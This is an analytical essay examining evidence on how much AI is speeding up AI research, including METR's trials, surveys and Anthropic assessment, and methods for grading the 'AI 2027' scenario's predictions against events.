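At the time, he guessed that the uplift was 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x for research work as a whole. If *C* is 1, algorithms would then improve 1.27 times as fast and AI overall 1.18 times as fast.

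The exponents are guesses too. Greenblatt considered labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and they give very different results:

| Researcher uplift | AI progress if the exponent is 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x | 1.05x | 1.10x | 1.13x |
| 1.55x | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |
| 7x | 1.53x | 2.28x | 2.94x |
| 12x | 1.74x | 2.95x | 4.13x |

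To double the speed of AI progress, researchers would need an uplift of 3.7x with the highest exponent, 5.3x with the middle one and 21x with the lowest. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) used a similar formula and got 4x to 9x. Cotra then raised the estimate to perhaps 10x, because a company that has been moving faster for months has used up its easy ideas faster.

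Anthropic's own estimate was much higher. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported an uplift of about 4x and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical, because a requirement of 40x corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25, below the range he considered plausible. Anthropic might have meant that its survey figure would have to reach 40x, in which case the actual uplift needed would be lower if the survey exaggerates.

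### What happened when METR timed people

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

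The slowdown finding is now out of date, because AI tools have improved a lot since then. The gap between what developers felt and what METR measured still matters, because most later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. But the 40-point figure comes from one small study, and people who have used AI for longer may be better judges.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before.

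| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.2x |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

METR thought the real uplift was probably higher. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR was paying $50 an hour, down from $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

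A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose nine tasks take four hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it. The ten tasks take 56 hours in total without AI and 38 with it, an uplift of nearly 1.5x. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no uplift.

A smaller problem was that developers running several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Another was that one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence about how large the speed-up had become. A trial of open-source developers also doesn't measure the speed-up at an AI company, where staff may have better models and different work.

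### Asking people how much AI helps

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. Their median estimate of how much faster AI made their tasks was 3x. METR also asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x.

The speed-up from AI can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. In a 40-hour week, a researcher might spend 36 hours on work where AI makes no difference and four hours getting AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 116 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 2.9x. But without AI, the researcher wouldn't have built the charts and dashboards. If they are worth eight hours of the researcher's other work, the gain in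 value is only 1.1x.

METR found reasons to doubt even the value figures. Seven people answered 10x or more to at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed, so the sample may also have been unrepresentative.

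The respondents estimated that their uplift was 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027. By these estimates, the benefit (uplift minus 1) doubled about every seven months in the first year, but would take about 20 months to double at the rate expected for the second. Kokotajlo's extrapolation of uplift assumes a doubling every five months. If the respondents are right about the coming year, his method predicts the Automated Coder years too early.

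Anthropic's surveys have been less careful. The company asked fewer than 20 people about each of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then polled 130 on Slack about Mythos Preview. The Mythos poll produced the 4x figure. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question or explained how seriously it took the answers, and he thought well-informed employees would put researcher uplift closer to 1.5x. If 4x were true, he said, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

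In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic continued its informal polls, and by October, staff who responded with emoji on Slack said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

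An uplift of 12x in Greenblatt's sense would make AI progress nearly three times as fast. The emoji poll can't support that conclusion. Staff may have been thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, many of which they would never have done by hand. The question's wording could also inflate the answers, since someone willing to report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The rise from 4x to 12x may still reflect a real improvement, but only if staff understood the question the same way each time.

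### Counting code and completed tasks

Records of work don't depend on people's memories, but they still don't measure how valuable the work was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In July 2026, Kwa argued that this made it plausible that coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift above 2x.

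The argument depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. If coding and other work contribute equally to research, as labour and computing power do in Greenblatt's formula, eight times as much code raises output by √8, or 2.8x. But if each piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of thinking and testing, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding can at most double their output of useful code, so most of the extra code in an eightfold increase would be of little use. One commenter described a team that now tries more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa acknowledged that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

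In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

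OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving writing code for running models. The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

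A success rate doesn't translate directly into uplift, because someone has to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the person does it by hand if the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Uplift if explaining and checking takes 30 minutes | Uplift if it takes an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.1x | 0.9x |
| 46% | 1.4x | 1.1x |
| 79% | 2.7x | 1.8x |

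An agent that succeeds 25% of the time and needs an hour of attention wastes time overall. The rise in success rate from 23% in March to 46% in October could therefore have turned a tool that saved little or no time into one that clearly helps. These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agent.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median researcher would give up an estimated 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. This is a better question than "how many times faster are you?" because it makes people compare AI with something whose value they know. The answers are still opinions about a hypothetical trade.

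### What METR found inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how Anthropic let METR examine internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

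The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most employees, which matters because a model can help with research long before its launch. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) noted that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3x or 3x.

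The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

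Including other developers' models in the analysis reduced the figure to 1.4x. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores understate its models' abilities. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

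Even a true doubling wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores had an almost equally large acceleration, 90%, in 2024. That acceleration came with the rise of reasoning models, when AI was doing little research. Mowshowitz thought people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, and asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph.

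METR therefore had to judge the cause of the speedup separately. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's speedup. It thought other factors had contributed a lot in late 2025 but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall speed is 2x, AI alone would give a speed of about 1.8x.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious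 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered but couldn't reveal what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

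Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a list of what makes research faster would be valuable to a rival. The same reason would also be convenient for a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

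METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess, even from people who saw all the evidence. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but METR can't show its reasons, so a sceptical reader has little to evaluate.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed substantially on how much AI had sped up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reported that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's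 leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said the models might already have crossed this threshold. The risk report itself had expressed less confidence in its low rating than before. This was partly because models were reaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's best tests, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

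Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The estimate was 1.97, with a possible error of half or more in either direction, so the data could not show whether the true figure was above or below 2.

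### Is AI really the cause?

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, largely endorsed METR's findings in an early explainer but later had second thoughts. He argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were giving AI too much credit for the acceleration.

Tadepalli objected that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use to test ideas. If this experiment compute were twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, even without any help from AI. Tadepalli thought faster growth in experiment compute was very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

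Doubling AI progress takes an uplift of 5.3x if computing power for experiments is on trend, but only 3x if there is twice as much. There is no public figure for how Anthropic's computing power for experiments has grown, so both Tadepalli's alternative and the assumption that it stayed on trend are guesses.

The objection is weaker as an argument that AI didn't cause the acceleration. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. That part should count in an estimate of what would happen without AI, but not in a measure of how capable the AI is. It also shouldn't count in a forecast that the acceleration will continue, because a company can move its chips only once.

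Tadepalli also argued that the uplifts people were using had absurd consequences. The early explainer had used 7x. In Greenblatt's formula, a company with a researcher uplift of *L* could give up AI and break even only if its computing power for experiments rose by a factor of

*L*^(0.55/0.45)

For a 7x speedup, that factor is 10.8, so Anthropic should rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up AI. Tadepalli calculated that it should also rather lose 98% of its researchers, assuming that working seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. Tadepalli suspected that few of Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

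OpenAI's answers seem to support this. By the same reasoning, giving up 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount implies an uplift of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 gave them an uplift of 1.5x over working without AI, their total uplift would be about 2x. OpenAI may also get less from its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expected the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3x.

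The argument against 7x is strong, and it also counts against Cotra's 10x. Cotra was encouraged that 10x roughly matched the 12x from Anthropic's emoji polls, but those polls probably exaggerate, so the match is weak support. Cotra compared a real 10x uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If Anthropic's staff had that advantage, they should find Tadepalli's trades easy to accept.

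METR's estimate doesn't need an uplift that large, however. These are the uplifts that Greenblatt's formula gives if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration:

| Overall speed of progress | Due to AI | Uplift needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x, METR's main conclusion | 1.8x | 4.2x |
| 1.4x, using all developers' models | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| 1.3x, the low end of METR's range | 1.24x | 1.7x |

An uplift of 2x is about what METR's survey respondents reported and isn't far from what OpenAI's answers could mean. These figures don't account for the easy ideas that a faster company has already used up, so the uplift actually required is somewhat higher. Still, the evidence on uplift fits an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2x to 1.4x much better than 1.8x. METR saw evidence that might close the gap, but it can't publish it.

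Tadepalli's remaining objection was based on Google DeepMind's return to the group of leading AI companies. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting DeepMind as a serious competitor because they expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's better internal models to keep those companies ahead. Then DeepMind released Gemini 4 models that competed with the best. DeepMind's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance were the main factor in a company's speed, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind.

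DeepMind's recovery makes it less likely that one company's lead in AI will keep growing by itself. It is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up research, because DeepMind could have caught up by using more computing power or adopting methods its rivals had already proved, and its own researchers use AI too. Tadepalli conceded that DeepMind's internal models were probably still behind.

None of this evidence covers the step from automated research to TED-AI, which is where many people with long timelines expect the delay.

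### Looking for more discoveries

If AI is making research faster, there should eventually be more results. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined whether language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They used public records, so their approach doesn't rely on anyone's memory or on a company's permission.

The number of discoveries is an imperfect measure of whether AI is speeding up research, because it also depends on how many people are looking and how much they publish. If twice as many people search for software flaws because AI has made searching easy, the number of reported flaws could double without any individual becoming more productive. A count also gives minor and major improvements equal weight. AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, so public records omit the discoveries that would matter most to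 a fast scenario.

Public contests come closer to AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and each record builds on published changes. In April 2026, METR sorted these changes by whether they came from people or AI agents. In a contest like this, observers can see who contributed each idea and how much time it saved. But an experiment on a model that trains in minutes takes little compute, so an agent can try many ideas. At a leading company, testing a promising idea may tie up thousands of chips, and an agent that generates ideas faster will mostly lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

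## Turning "on track" into a number

METR compared Anthropic's speed with the company's past speed, but judging whether events are keeping pace with a scenario requires comparing them with the scenario's dates. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027* in February and August 2026 and reported the result as a pace-of-progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1x means events are on schedule, and 0.5x means they are moving at half the scenario's speed.

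### Stretching the calendar

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describe a method with four steps. A forecaster writes a detailed trajectory with dates, then waits. Next, the forecaster checks whether events are roughly following the trajectory or going somewhere else entirely, and if they are following it, estimates how fast. The last step is to speed up or slow down the rest of the trajectory to match. If *m* is the multiplier, then

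new date = publication date + (date in the scenario − publication date) / *m*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and places the takeoff between about January and December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months later. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, that range becomes 32 to 49 months.

| Speed relative to *AI 2027* | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
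| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |

The takeoff itself also gets longer, from 11 months to about 17 at 65% speed.

Most of the table's 11-month delay to takeoff was still a projection when the forecasters calculated it. By the end of 2025, nine months after publication, events moving at 65% of the scenario's pace had covered almost six months of its timeline, so they were about three months behind. The other eight months come from assuming that events will continue at the same pace.

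Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to fall behind slightly faster, because they thought training compute and the companies' workforces would grow more slowly. Adding that slowdown to the AI Futures Model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Neither adopted those dates as his own forecast. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year after that. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

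### The first grading

The February grading covered events up to the end of 2025. It scored 15 numerical predictions, which fell into these areas:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, best score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Depends on the curve | Growing fast | 0.66x or 1.04x |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
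| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44x |
| AI's uplift to software research | Rising from April 2025 | By December, about where the authors had thought it was in April | 0.17x |
| Computing power | Larger data centres and training runs | Probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 | Mostly on pace |

The valuation row is the easiest to follow. The scenario's leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation less than three months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach it, so it moved at a little under half the scenario's pace.

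Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, which the forecasters summarised as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters rejected these higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, according to a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Their main uncertainty is how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly.

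That is a good reason to stop computing power from making up nearly half of the average. But weighting the categories equally is also a choice, and it gives a lot of influence to uplift, which nobody can look up. Suppose five categories average 65% and one of them is uplift at 17%. Without it, the other four average 77%, and at that speed takeoff starts in July 2027 instead of December, so the least certain measurement would account for five months of delay.

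Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of their qualitative predictions on pace, but those are easier to get right. In the story, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, and few people use them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to find users. The scenario describes training a model to follow a written specification, which was already happening when it was published, and the forecasters admitted this was an easy prediction. They also recorded a miss, because OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the story, whereas the real lead among American companies looked more like zero to two months.

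Readers disputed some of these grades in the comments on AI Futures Project's blog. The forecasters had called AI's usefulness for bioweapons "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the risk level they assign to their models. One reader objected that the companies had done this as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for the higher level. Another asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when no existing model on the group's graph had anything like Agent-1's time horizon. That complaint seems fair, because a description such as "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" can fit a model much weaker than the one the forecasters had in mind.

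Some of the claims that matter most to the story can't be graded yet. A commenter on the forum copy pointed out that nobody can score "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

### The second grading

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures go into the average and how. Kokotajlo used 75%. A footnote on AI Futures Project's blog shows the calculation for the Automated Coder (AC):

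(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

This is the end of July 2027. The calculation assumes that AC arrives at the start of 2027 in the story, although Agent-3 doesn't automate coding until March. Starting from March instead gives October or November 2027. The earlier starting point is defensible because AC is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, the milestone the story was built on, but the scenario never gives a date for AC.

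The forecasters had changed the list of predictions since February. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because these were old, so SWE-bench, one of the worst misses, no longer counted. They also scored public and internal uplift separately and left out the computing power of China's leading company for lack of data.

Dropping early misses like this one makes the world look faster than it has been, because the formula applies the multiplier to the whole period since publication. There is a case for removing the prediction, since a benchmark score from the summer of 2025 is poor evidence about the pace of AI a year later, but the forecasters could have kept it and scored it by the date it came true. It was due within five months of publication, and after nine months the best score was still short of it at 81%, so progress was below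 5/9, or 56%, of the predicted speed.

If the two gradings were comparable, they would imply that the pace picked up in 2026. Nine months at 65% of the scenario's pace covers 5.9 months of its story, and 16 months at 75% covers 12. Events would therefore have covered 6.1 months of the story in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 88%. Some of that increase is probably real, since Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. The two averages are not enough to tell how much of the rest comes from the new list.

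The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. Its chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority. The forecasters saw no sign of this and thought they would probably have heard if it had happened. In both versions of their post, they said it was basically right that Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they estimated the gap at about seven months in one version and about four in the other. They thought AI companies had not reached the level of security described in the scenario, because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

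Their largest numerical error was about public attention. They had predicted that the public would come to see AI as a much more important issue, but the survey they had chosen showed no progress. They suspected the survey was a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter replied that the forecasters mostly hear from people interested in AI, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impression. One of the authors agreed that this was right for anyone with no other evidence.

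Another argument in the same discussion was that public attention doesn't affect AI's capabilities, so it shouldn't be included in an estimate of AI's speed. This is correct, and leaving attention out would raise the average. But a forecaster should make that kind of correction before seeing the result. If the survey had shown a surge of interest, no one might have objected to including it.

Kokotajlo gave the exercise little weight, moving his forecast only one month earlier because of it. He noted that 75% speed implies AC in mid-2027 and 60% implies early 2028, which he found interestingly close to the dates from his other methods.

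### Two curves for one prediction

The February scores for time horizon, 0.66x and 1.04x, come from the same METR data. The forecasters compared the data with two different curves.

The 0.66x score uses the curve on the faulty graph that the group shared when *AI 2027* came out. Lifland later explained that he had drawn the curve as a simplified version of the model, with each doubling of the horizon taking 15% less time than the last, and had set it to reach the superhuman coder at about the right date. The 1.04x score uses a simulation from the April 2025 model itself. The forecasters picked a central one from those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story.

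At 0.66x, takeoff would start in late November 2027, and at 1.04x in December 2026, before the story has it starting.

Either curve could reasonably be treated as the prediction. The 0.66x score is a fairer test of the forecasters' public record, because readers had seen only the graph and the forecasters chose the other curve after most of the data had come in. The 1.04x score uses a central simulation that matches the story's date, from a model that already existed in April 2025. It is better for estimating how fast AI is moving relative to a world in which coding is automated in March 2027, provided the April model was right about what such a world looks like. The model the forecasters published in December 2025 would have given a score between the two.

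The choice matters even more for 2026. The central curve from the April 2025 model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. The forecasters also fitted a curve to the same story by hand in their newer model, and it reaches about one working year. Three working weeks is 120 hours and a working year is about 2,000, so the curves are about four doublings apart. A reader asked which one was the prediction. An AI with a horizon of six working weeks at the end of 2026 would be about one doubling ahead of the first curve and three behind the second.

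### Slow progress or a wrong starting point

A few months after the first grading, Steve Newman, who writes about the future of AI, argued that the 65% average obscured the most important result. The fast part of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the forecasters had scored this uplift at only 17%. Newman wrote that the average was much higher mainly because of measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

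Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the 17% figure was misleading. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published the trial in which developers took longer with AI, so they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. They had since lowered that estimate. They said uplift had risen during 2025 about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A forecaster believes that uplift is 1.30x in April 2025 and predicts that it will reach 1.60x by the end of the year. It later turns out that uplift was 1.05x in April and rose to 1.35x by the end of the year.

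| Starting level used for the score | Predicted rise | Rise counted | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.30x, as the forecaster believed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 1.05x, the corrected level | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |

In this example, uplift is seven and a half months behind the prediction. If it keeps rising at the predicted rate, it will still be seven and a half months behind in 2027, and anything the forecaster expected in January will happen in August. Using 17% in the formula instead extends the 21 months to 126 and puts takeoff in October 2035.

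The forecasters were right that 17% is not a speed, and Newman corrected the post, but his underlying point still holds. AI was helping with research less than the scenario assumed, and that error matters because the forecasters were extrapolating from the present. The August update acknowledges this as a real way in which reality is behind schedule, but says it doesn't fit well into a measure of pace. A better report would give uplift as a delay in months and leave it out of the average.

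The same exchange showed how quickly a score can change. Newman had written that AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction. Lifland replied that the 80% averaged the revenue and valuation scores. He wrote that revenue alone was further ahead of the scenario than in February, and that valuation, which he had scored at 0.44x, was now about on trend because OpenAI and Anthropic were trading above $1 trillion on private markets. A reader who trusted only official funding rounds put both companies well below $1 trillion. By the autumn, Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion had passed the $55 billion that the scenario gives its leading company in 2026. Anthropic's market value in early December was still below the scenario's $2.5 trillion.

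### Other people's scorecards

Outsiders have also graded *AI 2027*, often reaching different verdicts from the same results. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) criticised an early tracker that claimed 100% accuracy, because the predictions it had marked as correct were obvious, very general or already true at publication. The post instead checked the two numerical predictions for mid-2025, which were 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The best scores at the time were about 75% and 45%. By the post's reasoning, if these milestones took six months instead of three, the whole scenario would run at half speed and a self-improving AI would arrive in 2029.

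Lifland mostly agreed that people should move their forecasts slightly later because of the results, but thought two early data points couldn't support much more than that. He also said the team had meant the end of August by "mid-2025", which the scenario had not made clear.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reached nearly the opposite verdict in October, concluding that the August predictions had come true late "by weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% and 62% on the two tests at the end of September, and a few days later an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on OSWorld.

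Commenters replied that the same results meant progress was 20% to 60% slower than predicted. Much of this disagreement is only about units. If a prediction for August comes true at the end of September, six months after publication, progress ran at 83% of the predicted speed if the deadline was the end of August, and 67% if it was the start. The same event can therefore be described as "a month late", which sounds trivial, or "a third slower", which sounds serious. When challenged, the post's author accepted a figure of about 25% slower and calculated that this would move the strangest events in the story from January to June 2027.

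The rest of the disagreement was about what to count. The makers of OSWorld had replaced it with a corrected version, on which one older model scored higher than before and another scored lower. On SWE-bench, Anthropic reported extra-high scores for Claude when it could make many attempts and choose among them. Whether those count changes both the starting level and the result:

| Scores counted | Spring 2025 | Summer 2025 | Share of the predicted gain |
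| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Public leaderboard | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Claude with many attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures are the harshest because they start from a high score and end with a lower kind of score. Comparing the same kind of score at both ends gives between half and two-thirds.

FutureSearch, whose dates were the latest in the original timelines forecast, also reviewed the scenario that October. Its *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) compared the scenario with the views of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought the industry was over-predicting and expected coding agents to take about a decade to work properly. The following April, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reported that parts of the forecast had started to come true.

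An independent tracker, run by a consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions and gives each one a status instead of a speed. AI agents collect the evidence every week and the consultant approves the changes. In 2026 the count was:

| Status | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

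The tracker rates 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding those that are emerging or can't be tested yet raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. Both percentages are shares of predictions, whereas the AI Futures Project's 65% is a speed, so its resemblance to the 51% is a coincidence. Counting statuses also gives a vague prediction as much weight as a precise one.

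In the tracker, most of the predictions about capabilities were late, while several about security and government were early, a difference that an average hides. For example, Agent-2 is a dangerous hacker in the story in early 2027, but about a year before that date Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself. If some parts of a story arrive early and others late, events are happening in a different order from the story's, and no single multiplier can correct for that.

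Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* poses a different difficulty, because a grader must first decide what its broad claims meant. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, published in mid-2026, graded eight of them. It rated three as on track, including the growth of effective compute and of investment, two as open, and two as too early to judge. It graded the remaining claim, that open-source models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage, as wrong because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind.

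A commenter objected that the best models were still proprietary and that investors clearly believed in the advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that a narrow reading of the claim had held up, but graded the broad one because Aschenbrenner's case for locking down AI companies depends on it. That choice is reasonable, but under the narrow reading the scorecard's only "wrong" would have been a much milder grade.

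This scorecard is better than the others at stating in advance what would change its grades. The verdict on open models goes back to "open" if they fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. "AGI by 2027" becomes "wrong" on 1 January 2028 if no AI has automated a meaningful share of AI research engineering, with "meaningful" to be defined before the deadline. Fixing the rules early stops the grader from adjusting them to suit the answer, though grading still requires judgement.

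Grades can also go out of date within months. A March 2026 evaluation of the essays called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because AI companies had revenue of no more than $60 billion a year and he had predicted $100 billion by the middle of the year. By the third quarter, Anthropic alone was above $60 billion.

### Can one multiplier describe a process that speeds up?

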